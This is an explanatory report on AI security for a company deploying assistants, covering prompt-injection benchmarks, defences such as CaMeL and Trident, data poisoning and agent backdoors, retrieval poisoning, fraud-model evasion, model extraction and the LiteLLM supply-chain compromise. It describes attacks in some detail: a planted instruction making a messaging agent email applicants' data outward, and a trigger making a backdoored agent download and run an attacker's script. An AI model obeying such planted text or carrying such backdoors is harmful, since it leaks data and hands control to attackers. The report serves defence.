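Gray Swan, the security firm that ran the competition, turned attacks from its 2026 rounds into a benchmark. The attacks are fixed, so the attacker cannot adapt. Anthropic reports that, on 1,804 of these attacks, the success rate against Claude Fable 5.1 was 0.1% on one attempt and 1.0% within 15 attempts. The rate within 15 attempts was 4.8% for Claude Opus 5. It was 9.2% for Gemini 3.7 Flash, the most resistant model from another developer in that comparison, and between 24% and 53% for most of the others. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026)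 gives rates within 15 attempts of 8.5% for GPT-6 Astra and 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol, on 1,810 attacks from the same rounds. Astra ran with its safeguards on, whereas the Claude models ran without their protections specific to prompt injection.

In OpenAI's internal test, Astra's failure rate on indirect attacks was only 0.21%. But OpenAI trained Astra against the same kind of automated attacker used in the test, so the outside firm's benchmark is the better guide to how Astra would handle unfamiliar attacks.

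A newer model is not always safer. *INFUSE* (October 2026), a benchmark covering several model families, measured compromise in an average of 19.6% of attacked runs when a language model judged the outcome and 15.4% when fixed rules did. When judged by the language model, the rate was 26.3% for GPT-5, 8.4% for the much smaller GPT-5 Nano and 12.6% for the later GPT-5.4.

Attacks succeed far more often when the attacker can train for the test. Gray Swan's automated attacker, Shade, trained on 40 coding scenarios against earlier Claude models and then had 200 attempts at each scenario against newer ones. Gray Swan later built a stronger version, trained for longer on more varied attacks. The table gives Anthropic's figures for the share of attempts that succeeded against models that reason before answering. The probes are an extra safeguard that inspects tool results before the model acts on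 them.

| Model | First attacker, no probes | First attacker, with probes | Stronger attacker, no probes | Stronger attacker, with probes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 9.26% | 2.05% | 56.87% | 12.80% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 9.70% | 2.42% | 86.87% | 34.09% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.68% | 0.39% | 90.93% | 18.21% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.30% | 0.09% | 19.47% | 15.76% |

Anthropic considers this a highly permissive test, since real attackers do not know the target's set-up and may be detected each time they try. That is fair for a system built in-house, but an attacker who targets a widely sold office assistant can rent the same product and practise in private. The figures are also a poor basis for ranking suppliers. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which used Shade on 85 recorded agent tasks, advises caution in comparing models because the attacker had trained against Claude.

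Attack success also depends on the kind of task, but the more vulnerable kind has changed over time. For Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, VentureBeat reports no successes in 200 attempts in a coding environment. When the model operated a computer through its screen without safeguards, the attacker's chance of success was 17.8% on the first attempt and 78.6% by the 200th. By September, Shade succeeded in only 2 of 2,800 attempts against Fable 5.1 in screen-based tasks, far below its rate in coding.

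Most of the coding failures recorded for Fable 5.1 came from an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. A separate classifier, meant to stop misuse for cyberattacks, had diverted many requests to it. All of the stronger attacker's successes came through the older model, and none of the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself led to a successful attack. A company that rents a model may therefore need to test the whole service, because the model named in the contract does not necessarily answer every request. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) announced the release of a successor on 9 November, so these results describe the previous version.

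The probes cut the stronger attacker's success rate against Fable 5.1 from 57% of attempts to 13%. But with 200 attempts per scenario, the attacker succeeded at least once in 36 of the 40 scenarios, compared with 38 without the probes.

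## Defences against prompt injection and the limits of guardrails

There are three main kinds of defence against prompt injection. A developer can train the model to ignore planted instructions. The developer or the customer can put filters around the model to block or alter suspicious inputs and outputs. An engineer can also limit what the system can do, so that even a successful injection causes little harm. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler et al., 2026) uses similar categories and points out that training and filtering generally rely on learned behaviour and offer no hard guarantee.

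The word "guardrail" covers measures of very different strength, such as a classifier that estimates whether an email is hostile and a rule that stops the mail tool from sending messages to unknown addresses. An attacker may find wording that misleads the classifier, but the rule blocks unknown addresses regardless of what the email says.

### Training and filters

To train a model against prompt injection, a developer collects or generates examples in which a document contains an instruction that the user did not give. Training adjusts the weights until the model does the user's task and ignores the planted instruction. The customer doesn't have to install anything, and the assistant keeps all its functions. But the model may not resist attacks unlike the training examples.

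An input filter is often a smaller model trained on harmless text and known attacks. It scores each piece of text, and the software blocks anything above a threshold. Other input defences rewrite the prompt, for instance by deleting whatever looks like an instruction, marking text from outside sources or repeating the user's request after that text. Output filters check the model's answer or its next action, as Microsoft's link filter did in the EchoLeak case.

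A stricter threshold blocks more attacks but also more legitimate customer requests. If the insurer received 20,000 harmless emails a day and its filter wrongly blocked 1% of them, 200 customers and suppliers would wait for an answer each day.

### Twelve defences against attackers who adapt

In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections. Their developers had mostly tested these defences against fixed lists of known attacks or weak automated attackers, and most had reported attack success rates near zero. Nasr and colleagues instead adapted their attacks to each defence, gave their automated attackers plenty of computing power and ran a competition with more than 500 human participants. They measured how often the attacks achieved their goal.

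| Kind of defence | Number tested | Success rate of adaptive automated attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Wording added to the prompt | 3 | Above 95% against each |
| Training on known attacks | 3 | 96% to 100% |
| Filters that detect attacks | 4 | 71% against one, above 90% against the others |
| Hidden checks that attackers are not supposed to know about | 2 | One failed every time; 76% against the other, or 95% when the attacker knew its design |

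One of the trained models had a reported attack success rate of 2% on a benchmark's fixed attacks, compared with 96% in the new test. On a subset of scenarios where the researchers compared human and automated attackers, automated search succeeded in 69% and the human participants, taken together, succeeded in all of them.

The percentages come from different tests, so they cannot be used to rank the defences. Nasr and colleagues also tested whether each defence could be broken, not how much effort that would take. A filter that a determined expert can defeat may still stop a criminal who sends the same crude email to a thousand companies, and the researchers consider detectors useful for this.

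Adding more filters helps less than simple arithmetic suggests. If a filter and a model each stopped 90% of attacks independently, only 1% would get past both. But an adaptive attacker looks for text that gets past both at once, and Nasr and colleagues found such text even when they combined several detectors.

Newer models resist fixed attacks much better, but they remain vulnerable to a well-trained attacker, as the tests of Claude Fable 5.1 showed. None of the 12 defences placed built-in limits on what the system could do.

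### Permissions, approval and separation

Least privilege, the simplest limit, prevents an email from making the assistant send a file that its account cannot open. But the assistant needs some sensitive files for its work, and an injection can still make it leak those through email it is permitted to send. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025), an analysis of defences for companies, therefore recommends checking where the data in each action came from, as well as whether the system may use the tool.

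Human confirmation requires a person to approve a risky action before the software takes it. The software shows the claims handler the message's recipient, text and attachments, and sends it only if the handler agrees. This protects the insurer only if the handler reads the requests. Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, warns that people who constantly have to approve actions may start saying yes to everything.

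The third limit is to separate planning from reading outside text. In 2023, Willison proposed a version that uses two language models. A privileged model plans the task and can use tools, but never reads outside text. A quarantined model reads that text but has no tools, so an injected instruction can reach only a model that cannot act on it.

Willison's design still let an attacker change the data used in a plan. Suppose the handler asks the assistant to send a claim number to the repair garage whose address is in the latest email. A sentence planted in that email cannot add a step to the plan, but it can make the quarantined model return the attacker's address instead of the garage's. The assistant then follows the correct plan but sends the claim number to the attacker.

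### CaMeL

Debenedetti and colleagues closed this gap in a 2025 paper from Google DeepMind. Their system, CaMeL (short for "capabilities for machine learning"), would handle the garage request as follows:

1. The privileged model reads the handler's request and a description of the tools. It writes a short program in a restricted form of Python that fetches the email, extracts the address and sends the claim number.
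2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program. It fetches the email and stores the text without showing it to the privileged model.
3. The quarantined model reads the email and returns a value in the form the program requires, in this case an email address.
4. The interpreter labels each value with its source and who may read it. These labels are the "capabilities". The address came from an outside email, so the interpreter treats it, and anything derived from it, as untrusted.
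5. Before each tool call, the interpreter applies a security policy, a short function that looks at the values and their labels. The policy might allow the message only if the address is on the insurer's list of garages. Otherwise, the software can refuse or ask the handler.

CaMeL would also have prevented the theft in the hail example. The handler asked only what was outstanding on the claims, so the program would have searched, summarised and displayed the result. It would have had no step for sending mail, whatever the stranger wrote in the email.

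Willison quotes the CaMeL paper's claim that the system "effectively solves" AgentDojo, a benchmark of 97 tasks in office work, banking, team chat and travel. Later tests confirm the security result, but CaMeL completed fewer than half of the harmless tasks. *Trident* (2026), which proposes a successor, tested CaMeL with the model GPT-4.1. None of 909 attacks succeeded, compared with 34.1% when the model had no defence. With no attack under way, CaMeL reduced the number of completed tasks from 80 to 41 (82.5% to 42.3%). In *SecureClaw* (2026), another comparison of defences, CaMeL stopped all 629 attacks but completed only 29 of the 97 harmless tasks.

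Many tasks fail because the privileged model has to write the whole program before anything reads the data. If the handler says "do what this customer asks", the steps depend on an email that the privileged model is not allowed to see. On a *Trident* benchmark made up mostly of such tasks, CaMeL with GPT-4.1 completed 116 of 1,215 runs. In 574 runs, its policy blocked an action that contained nothing from the attacker, because the action depended on untrusted data.

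Peters-Gill and colleagues tested CaMeL in multi-agent systems on a set of multi-step professional tasks. Task completion fell by an average of 21.6 percentage points across five models, but by only 13.4 points for the two strongest, GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5. They had switched off the policies in step 5, so full protection would probably reduce completion further. The company must also write those policies and keep them up to date.

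### Successors in 2026

CaMeL's guarantee covers one agent and can fail when several work together. Peters-Gill and colleagues connected three CaMeL agents: a coordinator, an agent that read a database of job applicants and an agent that sent messages. They planted an instruction in the database. The coordinator correctly handled it as untrusted data but included it in a request to the messaging agent. The messaging agent treated everything in that request as coming from its user and emailed the applicants' details to an outside address.

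The proposed fix, multi-CaMeL, sends instructions and data between agents through separate channels and keeps the labels attached to the data. On a multi-agent version of AgentDojo, an average of 12.9% of attacks succeeded with no defence, 0.2% with separate CaMeL agents and none with multi-CaMeL. The test used a fixed set of attacks, and GPT-5.5 resisted all of them without any of these defences, so the result provides little evidence about attackers who adapt.

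*CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) checks the program before it runs. In one of its examples, a SOC requires approval before an agent isolates a machine. CaMeL would detect a missing approval only at the isolation step, perhaps after a long and expensive analysis. CaMeLoT maps the paths the program could take, finds any path without an approval and sends it back to the privileged model for correction. The insurer could use such a check to ensure its triage agent never plans to isolate a server without an analyst's approval.

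Other projects apply advance planning to more kinds of assistant. *SPA* (2026) covers assistants that keep data between requests, where text planted during one task could otherwise affect a later one. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) covers agents that operate a computer screen, but a manipulated image got past even its strongest check.

Trident lets the plan change as data arrives, which is meant to allow it to complete tasks that fail under CaMeL. It uses three models. The planner chooses actions but never reads untrusted text, a second model reads that text but has no tools, and a third writes the rules for the task from trusted information only. Ordinary software checks every output against these rules and wider limits set by an administrator.

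The planner can send the reading model questions that have a fixed list of possible answers. A yes-or-no answer gives the planner one bit of information, and a choice among three approved garages gives it log₂ 3 ≈ 1.58 bits. The planner can pass free text, such as the wording of a reply, to a tool but cannot read it.

The software adds up the bits and stops at a set budget. If the user's decisions and the models' random choices are held fixed, an attacker with a budget of B bits can steer the agent into at most 2ᴮ different courses of action. This bound is loose in practice. The median run on *Trident*'s benchmark used 19 to 26 bits for answers and another 5 to 10 for messages about whether a step had worked, and 24 bits would allow almost 17 million courses of action. Even a single bit can do harm if it selects a damaging action that the rules permit. The budgets never ran out in the tests,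 so the good results came from the sealed text, the rules and user approval.

Trident did much better than CaMeL on tasks whose steps depend on the data. With GPT-4.1, it completed 54% of tasks under attack, compared with 10% for CaMeL. No attack succeeded when the user rejected every approval request that showed the attacker's action. When the user approved everything, 3.4% to 4.8% of attacks succeeded, depending on the model, and an attack adapted to Trident raised the rate to 10%.

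Trident asked for approval about once per task, and fewer than one in ten of its requests showed an attacker's action. A user who clicks "yes" out of habit would therefore usually be right, which makes the habit hard to break. Trident also raised the cost of an AgentDojo run with GPT-4.1 to about 12 cents, ten times the cost without a defence.

### Vassilev's theorem

Some researchers have asked whether a perfect guardrail is possible even in principle. Apostol Vassilev, a senior scientist at NIST, argues that it is not. Vassilev (2025), in *Robust AI Security and Alignment*, bases the argument on Gödel's incompleteness theorem, in a form that Gregory Chaitin published in 1974. The journal *IEEE Security & Privacy* published the proof in May 2026. The argument has five steps:

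1. **The set of forbidden prompts is infinite.** If it were finite, it would have a longest member. Anyone could put a harmless sentence in front of that prompt and get a longer one that the policy should also forbid.
2. **A guardrail is a finite checker.** The checker is a program that receives a statement and a proposed proof, and accepts only if the statement is true and the proof is valid.
3. **Some forbidden prompts have no short description.** Consider the statement "every program that outputs prompt x is longer than n bits". There are only finitely many programs of n bits or fewer, and each outputs at most one prompt. The statement must therefore be true of infinitely many forbidden prompts.
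4. **For large n, the checker can never confirm this statement.** If it could, a search program could try every forbidden prompt and every proof until the checker accepted one, and then output that prompt. The search program consists of some fixed code and the number n, which takes up only about log₂ n bits. If n is a million and the fixed code is 10,000 bits long, the whole program has about 10,020 bits. It would output a prompt that supposedly no program of a million bits or fewer can output, which is a contradiction.
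5. **Some harmful prompts will therefore evade any policy.**

Steps 3 and 4 follow Chaitin, but they do not imply step 5. The statement that the checker cannot confirm is about the length of programs, and a filter can block an email without knowing the length of the shortest program that outputs it.

Suppose the insurer forbids every prompt that contains the word "merger". There are infinitely many such prompts, and a very short program can recognise all of them. The program cannot prove how hard most of them are to describe, but it still blocks every one. An even simpler filter, which blocks every prompt, is finite, fits Vassilev's premises and lets no attack through.

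Another problem is that the search program in step 4 must already be a perfect filter, because it goes through the forbidden prompts in order of length and so has to identify the forbidden ones. The proof also works if the program searches all possible prompts, but then the contradiction no longer depends on what the policy forbids.

Vassilev gives a second version of the theorem for real systems, which limit prompt length. In one of its two cases, short programs can output every forbidden prompt, so the statement about program length is false. Vassilev counts the checker's failure to confirm this false statement as support for the theorem, but the theorem requires a true statement that the checker misses. He is right that nobody could test every prompt that fits into a modern model, but that follows from the number of possible prompts and does not require Gödel.

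Coverage of the proof has mostly restated it, and nobody appears to have published a critique or reply. Vassilev's informal argument is more persuasive. Human language is ambiguous, and a question about how criminals break bank encryption could come from a historian, a student or a thief. A filter may be unable to tell which from the words alone.

### A limit that takes legitimate users into account

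A filter can stop every attack by blocking every prompt, so a useful theorem has to concern filters that also let legitimate requests through. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) requires a filter to accept innocent prompts with high probability, and assumes that it runs much faster than the model it protects.

The proof uses time-lock puzzles, a cryptographic method of hiding a message so that anyone can read it after a set amount of computation. An attacker hides a harmful request in such a puzzle and disguises it as an innocent prompt. The model has enough time to solve the puzzle and follow the request, but the filter does not, so it cannot tell the prompt from an innocent one. The filter therefore cannot block these harmful prompts without also blocking innocent ones.

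The result assumes that such puzzles exist, and it shows only that some language models cannot have a fast and reliable prompt filter. The insurer's rented model may not be one of them, and Ball and colleagues concede that the model they construct behaves in a contrived way. The theorem also does not cover a filter with as much computing time as the model. Their argument concerns the content of prompts, so it does not affect a rule that lets the mail tool write only to addresses in the claim file.

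### The case for monitoring and updating

NIST presents Vassilev's proof as a reason for companies to treat AI security as ongoing work. It recommends constant red-teaming (searching for new attacks before criminals find them), regular guardrail updates, and preparation to limit damage and recover quickly when an attack succeeds. The aim is to make new attacks cost more than attackers can afford.

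The theorem adds little support for this advice. An updated guardrail is still a finite checker, so if the proof showed that every guardrail fails, that would include updated ones. The proof also doesn't establish how much harder an update makes an attack.

The experiments of Nasr and colleagues are better evidence, but they support some parts of the advice more than others. They strongly support red-teaming, because attackers who adapted found weaknesses that fixed tests had missed. The case for updates is mixed, because an update can stop criminals from reusing a known attack, but the models trained on known attacks still failed against new ones. Neither the theorem nor the experiments show that regular updates would make attacks too expensive. The advice to limit damage has the firmest basis, since CaMeL and its successors reduce harm without recognising each attack.

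### Defending the office assistant

The insurer rents its model and cannot train it, but it can choose a supplier whose model resists attacks well and test the complete service before buying. Staff would lose no functions through these measures. The remaining risk is an attacker who has practised on the same product.

Filters could scan incoming mail, remove outside links and images from the assistant's answers, and hold back messages that contain medical data. They would stop many crude attacks, but an email that reads like ordinary business could still get through, as one did in EchoLeak. Some genuine customers would also wait longer for a reply.

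Design limits would reduce the possible harm most. The insurer could have the assistant plan each task from the handler's request alone, and require approval before it sends medical reports to any address not already in the claim file. The insurer would also have to block leaks through automatic image loading. The hail email could then no longer cause the assistant to send reports to a stranger without approval.

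The planted text could still distort the summary, because the assistant has to read the email to summarise it. *Securing LLM Agents Need Intent-to-Execution Integrity* (2026) calls this kind of attack judgment manipulation. The planted text can be a false statement rather than a command. For example, an email might falsely state that an engineer has approved a repair, and the handler might pay the claim because the assistant repeated that statement. A busy handler might also approve a message to the wrong person.

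Staff would also lose some convenience, because an assistant that plans in advance cannot simply "deal with" a customer's email. For those tasks, the insurer could let the assistant read the email and draft a reply but give it no way to send anything. The handler would then check the recipient and attachments and send the reply.

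## Attacks on training data, models and the AI supply chain

Prompt injection reaches a model through text it processes while running. An attacker can also act earlier, by planting examples in the training data or tampering with the files and packages a company uses to build its AI system. Other attacks leave the system unchanged, and the attacker only sends inputs and studies the answers, to get a wrong result or learn secret information.

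### Poisoning and backdoors

An attacker can poison a model by getting examples into its training set, without access to its weights. Some poisoned models contain a backdoor, which means they behave normally until the input includes a trigger, a word or pattern the attacker chose. Ordinary tests rarely include the trigger, so they usually don't reveal the backdoor.

A fraudster who controls a repair garage could send the insurer many small, genuine claims. Investigators would correctly mark them as honest, so checking the labels would not expose the attack. The next version of the fraud-scoring model would learn to give claims with the garage's name a lower score, and the fraudster could then submit a large false claim through the garage.

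Developers train language models on text from the public web, where anyone can publish. Researchers used to assume that an attacker had to control a fixed percentage of that text, which would make large models very hard to poison. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, a joint project of the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute. They trained 72 models of 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion weights from scratch and mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training data.

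Each poisoned document began with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by the trigger and several hundred random word fragments. According to Anthropic, the trigger was the word "SUDO" in angle brackets. A successful backdoor made the model write gibberish after the trigger and normal text otherwise.

The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 at every model size, even though the largest model had trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. Those 250 documents made up about 420,000 of the 260 billion text fragments in the largest model's training data, or 0.00016%. Souly and colleagues found the same pattern in fine-tuning, the shorter training that adapts a finished model to a task. The attack's success depended on the number of poisoned examples, even when they increased the clean data from 1,000 examples to 100,000.

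The experiment does not show that 250 documents could make a commercial assistant steal data. Producing gibberish is a simple behaviour and does little harm beyond making the model unavailable. The largest model was small by current standards, and the researchers did not test whether the backdoor survives the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant. They also put the documents straight into the training set, whereas a real attacker would have to get them past the supplier's filters.

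*Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) estimates how hard it would be to poison training data by posting comments on other people's websites. The study found comment sections on 3.4% of 181,857 web pages. In simulations, 71.9% of planted comments survived the conversion of the page to plain text, and 5.5% of those survived filtering. A comment on a random page therefore has about a 0.13% chance (0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055) of ending up in the training data. At that rate, planting 250 poisoned documents would require attempts on roughly 190,000 pages, which is feasible with automated commenting. Some suppliers also use a model to rewrite their training text. In a test, this step removed the gibberish attack but left about two-thirds of planted false claims.

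### A backdoor in an agent

A backdoor is more dangerous in an agent that can run commands. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) planted documents, written like manuals or change logs, stating that a certain trigger calls for a certain command. The command downloads and runs a script from the attacker's server, so the attacker can change the script at any time. The researchers then trained the models as agents on clean data only.

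One of the triggers was any file path containing the word "anthropic", which could occur naturally on a computer at the targeted company. When 0.1% of the training text was poisoned, this trigger led the largest model, with 4 billion weights, to produce the command at least once in 32 tries on 92.7% of test prompts. A rare string of symbols, which the attacker would have to place in the agent's input, did so on 10.5%. The poisoned models did as well as clean ones on ordinary benchmarks.

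But 0.1% of the text was about 500,000 documents. With 2,500 documents and the rare trigger, the command appeared within 32 tries on only 1.4% of prompts. The figure of 250 documents therefore does not apply to this more harmful behaviour, at least in models of this size.

Researchers disagree on whether larger models are more vulnerable. Hu and colleagues found that the file-path trigger's success rate rose from 13.1% in the smallest model to 92.7% in the largest. Graf and colleagues planted a preference for one company over a rival and found that later training removed more of the effect in larger models. The results may differ because a fixed command and a mild preference respond differently to the same training.

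A supplier can choose its sources carefully and filter or rewrite the text, but it has to find a few bad documents among billions. *Be Kind, Rewrite* (2026) reports that there is not yet an effective way to remove a backdoor that a deployed model learned in fine-tuning. Hu and colleagues consider it more practical to restrict and check what the agent does. The insurer's triage agent has no reason to download and run scripts, so an administrator can block that action whether or not the model has a backdoor.

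### Poisoning a document store

The office assistant answers from documents it retrieves, a method called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). An attacker can mislead it by planting a false document in a shared folder, without changing the model's weights. The document only has to contain a false statement and needs no instructions for the model. The attack works as soon as the search finds the document and ends when someone deletes it, whereas poisoned training data affects the model until the supplier retrains or replaces it.

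In *PoisonedRAG*, Zou, Geng and colleagues (2024) identified two conditions for a successful attack. The search must rank the planted text among its top results, and the text must lead the model to the attacker's answer. They wrote one part of the text for each condition and joined the two. Against the insurer, an attacker might begin the text with the question "Does home cover include flood damage to sheds?" and continue with an invented rule. Adding five such texts per question to a store of 2.7 million produced the attacker's answer to 97% of the questions in one set. The attacker could neither read the store nor query the model.

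A smaller database can make it easier for a planted entry to dominate search results. In the policy database studied in *Knowledge Base Poisoning Attacks and Defense for Policy-Aware LLM-RAG Framework* (2026), one planted rule made up 1.6% of the rules, but the search retrieved it for about 85% of prompts.

Defences against this attack are difficult to evaluate. Dahal and Xiong (2026), in *Prevented is Not Protected*, tested a defence called TrustRAG on 100 questions with one planted passage each. The attacker's false answer appeared in 60 responses both with and without the defence, but many of the defended responses mentioned it only to question or reject it. Another language model judged that 35 responses endorsed the false answer without the defence, compared with 11 with it. A simple instruction to be cautious about unreliable evidence instead raised the number from 35 to 61.

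Dahal and Xiong also tested a detector that looks for odd patterns in the search scores. It caught 59 of 60 successful attacks when one of the five retrieved passages was poisoned, and none when all five were. *Semantic Chameleon* (2026) cites a benchmark of 13 poisoning methods and seven defences in which combining defences worked best but still left some risk.

The insurer can avoid much of this by controlling who can write to the store. If the assistant takes policy terms only from a folder that the underwriters maintain, a stranger's document cannot affect the terms it uses. An employee with access could still plant a false rule, so the store should also record who changed what.

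### Evasion

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered so that a model gets it wrong, although the right answer has not changed. A driver still recognizes a stop sign with a few stickers on it, but an image classifier may label it as something else. For the insurer, an adversarial example would be a false claim edited until the fraud-scoring model rates it as honest.

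Suppose the model used only three facts and calculated

z = −2 + 0.5a + 1.2n + 0.8w,

where a is the amount in thousands of pounds, n is 1 if the policy is less than 30 days old, and w is 1 if the claim names no witness. Otherwise n and w are 0. The score is 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), and the claims software automatically pays anything below 0.3. A fraudster could make these changes one after another:

| Version of the false claim | z | Score |
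|---|---|---|
| £4,000, new policy, no witness | 2.0 | 0.88 |
| An accomplice acts as witness | 1.2 | 0.77 |
| The fraudster also waits until the policy is 30 days old | 0.0 | 0.50 |
| The fraudster also cuts the amount to £2,000 | −1.0 | 0.27 |

The accident is as invented as before, but the insurer now pays £2,000 without an investigation.

Someone who knows the weights can calculate which changes lower the score most. The same method works on real models, which are more complicated, if the attacker computes how quickly the score changes with each field. A fraudster without the weights can submit different claims and note which ones the insurer pays, or build a substitute model, find claims that get past it, and hope they also get past the real one.

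The insurer could add altered claims like these, correctly labelled, to the training data, which helps against the alterations it has thought of. Information that a fraudster cannot easily change is a more durable defence, such as a repair bill that the insurer has confirmed with the garage. The insurer could also send a random 2% of low-scoring claims to an investigator. A ring that filed 50 low-scoring forgeries would then have a 64% chance of at least one investigation (1 − 0.98⁵⁰ ≈ 0.64), however well it understood the model.

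### Copying a model and exposing its training data

In model extraction, an attacker copies a model by collecting its answers. The simplified fraud model would be easy to copy if it returned exact scores, because a fraudster could calculate z from each score as ln(score/(1 − score)). A claim with every field at zero scores 0.119, which gives the constant, −2. With three more claims that each change one field, the fraudster can find the three weights. If the fraudster sees only whether the insurer paid, each claim provides at most one bit of information, and copying the model takes far longer.

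Nobody can solve for the weights of a large language model this way, so an attacker instead sends it many prompts, records the answers and trains another model to imitate them. The copy will not be exact, but it may be good enough to sell or to practise attacks on. The attacker needs only an ordinary customer account and enough money for the queries. A supplier can limit the number of queries, withhold detailed scores and look for accounts used to query the model systematically. These measures make copying slower and more expensive but cannot prevent it while customers receive useful answers.

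An attacker who steals the weights file gets an exact copy of the model, but first needs access to the place where the company stores it. A stolen cloud password may be enough. Companies can therefore protect the weights as they would other valuable files, by limiting who has access, encrypting the files, and triggering an alarm or a block when a machine sends out an unusually large amount of data.

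Membership inference tries to establish whether a particular record was in the training data. Models often fit the examples they trained on slightly better than new ones. An attacker who already has the details of someone's insurance claim can submit them to the model and compare its score with those of similar models trained without that record. If an insurer trained a model only on claims it had investigated for fraud, membership would reveal that it had investigated that person. *RAGSentinel* (2026) notes that an attacker who can see retrieval scores may also be able to infer what a document store contains.

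Differential privacy is the main defence with a mathematical guarantee. The developer adds random noise during training so that including or excluding any one record changes the probability of every possible result by at most a factor of e^ε, for a chosen ε. If ε is 1, an attacker who starts out 50% sure that a record was in the data can become at most 73% sure (e/(1 + e) ≈ 0.73). A smaller ε gives more privacy but requires more noise, which usually makes the model less accurate. Hiding exact scores is easier and also hinders extraction.

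### Model files that run code

A model file should contain only numbers, but some formats can also contain commands. Pickle, the Python format that many older PyTorch model files use, stores a list of instructions for rebuilding objects in memory. One of these instructions can call any function available on the machine, so an attacker can add a call that connects to an outside server when someone loads the file. Krawczyk and colleagues list malicious files in the pickle and PyTorch formats that investigators found on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models.

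Safer formats such as safetensors store a description of each block of numbers, followed by the numbers. The loading program copies the numbers into memory, and the format has no instruction for calling a function. This removes the usual way of running code through a model file, but the numbers may still contain a backdoor, and a download may include separate Python files that the user has to run. If the insurer needs a model that exists only as a pickle file, its staff can load it on an isolated machine with no stored passwords or network connection and save the numbers in a safer format.

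### The LiteLLM release of October 2026

AI systems also depend on ordinary software packages. LiteLLM is an open-source gateway that lets a company's programs reach models from many suppliers. It stores the access keys for all those suppliers, which makes it an attractive target.

In March 2026, attackers published malicious versions of LiteLLM. Security Affairs' *Malicious LiteLLM versions linked to TeamPCP supply chain attack* traces the attack to 28 February, when an automated program stole an access token from Trivy, a security scanner. Trivy's maintainers cleaned up, but the attackers kept some access. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) names Trivy as the likely entry point and announces a new release pipeline (the automated system that builds and publishes the software) with isolated environments and stronger checks.

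The new pipeline did not prevent a second attack. In May, a LiteLLM master key ended up in a public code repository, according to *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release* (Wang, 2026). *Leaked LiteLLM Master Key Let Attackers Steal GitHub Tokens* (The Hacker News, 2026) reports that nobody revoked it. Attackers used the key to steal three tokens for GitHub, which hosts LiteLLM's code. They used stolen tokens both to submit the malicious change and to approve it, according to *LiteLLM Compromised in Fresh Supply Chain Attack* (Arghire, 2026). A rule requiring a second person to approve each release therefore offered no protection.

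According to LiteLLM, its own pipeline "built, signed and published" the malicious version 1.107.0 on 21 October. The version was available on PyPI, the main public source of Python packages, from 11:39 to 13:23 UTC. KIberblick's *LiteLLM 1.107.0 war ein Credential-Stealer* (2026) reports that several labels on ready-made container images, including "latest", pointed to infected copies until 14:20. Companies that automatically fetched the latest image during those hours got the malware.

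The compromised LiteLLM package contained a password stealer and a conventional backdoor, which lets an attacker back into a machine. Singh (2026) found in *Compromised LiteLLM 1.107.0 on PyPI Installs a Credential Stealer and Backdoor* that both ran every time any Python program started, even one unrelated to LiteLLM. The stealer collected cloud credentials, browser passwords and the model suppliers' keys stored in LiteLLM's database. Affected companies therefore had to replace every credential that the machine could reach, as well as remove the package.

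Using a lock file is one of two simple habits that would have protected most users. The file records the exact version and checksum of each package, so new releases are not installed automatically. In its *Incident Report* (2026) on the March attack, PyPI counted more than 119,000 downloads of the malicious versions in 2 hours and 32 minutes. From this, it estimated that 40% to 50% of all LiteLLM installations were fetching the newest version without a lock file.

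The other habit is a cooldown, under which the installer ignores any package less than, say, three days old. PyPI removed both malicious releases within three hours, so a cooldown would have blocked them. Urgent security fixes need an exemption, or the cooldown delays them too. A cooldown also depends on someone else finding the malware first, and in March PyPI acted after 13 users had reported it.

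### Connectors and agent extensions

A connector links an AI system to an outside tool or data source, often through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for such links. In April 2026, the security firm OX Security disclosed that part of Anthropic's MCP development kit ran any command it received. LiteLLM reports that an attacker needed a valid access key to exploit this flaw in its software, and its developers have since fixed it.

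In May, another attack put malicious code into more than 170 JavaScript packages and two Python packages, including the Python package from the model developer Mistral. LiteLLM was not affected because it contacts Mistral's service directly instead of using that package. Companies can reduce their exposure to such attacks by using fewer packages.

Agent extensions add instructions as well as code. Suppose the insurer installs an extension that looks up vehicle registrations. The office assistant's software puts the extension's description into the prompt to tell the model when to use it. A malicious description can therefore work as a prompt injection even if nobody uses the extension, and scanning the code for malware would not find it. The supplier may also change the description in a later update. The insurer should review both the text and the code, pin the approved version, and run the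 extension under an account that can only look up registrations.

### What signatures and bills of materials can prove

A digital signature on a model file proves that someone with a particular secret key signed that file and that nobody has changed it since. A provenance record states where the file came from, for instance which pipeline built it from which source code. An AI bill of materials lists the parts of a system, such as the model and its version, the training datasets and the software packages.

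| Record | What it can establish | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Signature | The file is the one the key holder signed | Whether the signer was honest, or had lost control of the key or pipeline |
| Provenance record | Which pipeline built the file, and from what | Whether the source code and training data were clean |
| AI bill of materials | Which systems contain a given model, dataset or package | Whether the list is complete, and how the model behaves |

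A signature would reveal that a criminal had replaced the fraud-scoring model's weights on the insurer's server. Within minutes of the October announcement, the security team could have used a bill of materials to find every system that depended on LiteLLM. PyPI recommends provenance records because they help users notice a release that did not come through the project's usual process. In October, however, the malicious release came through the usual process and had a genuine signature.

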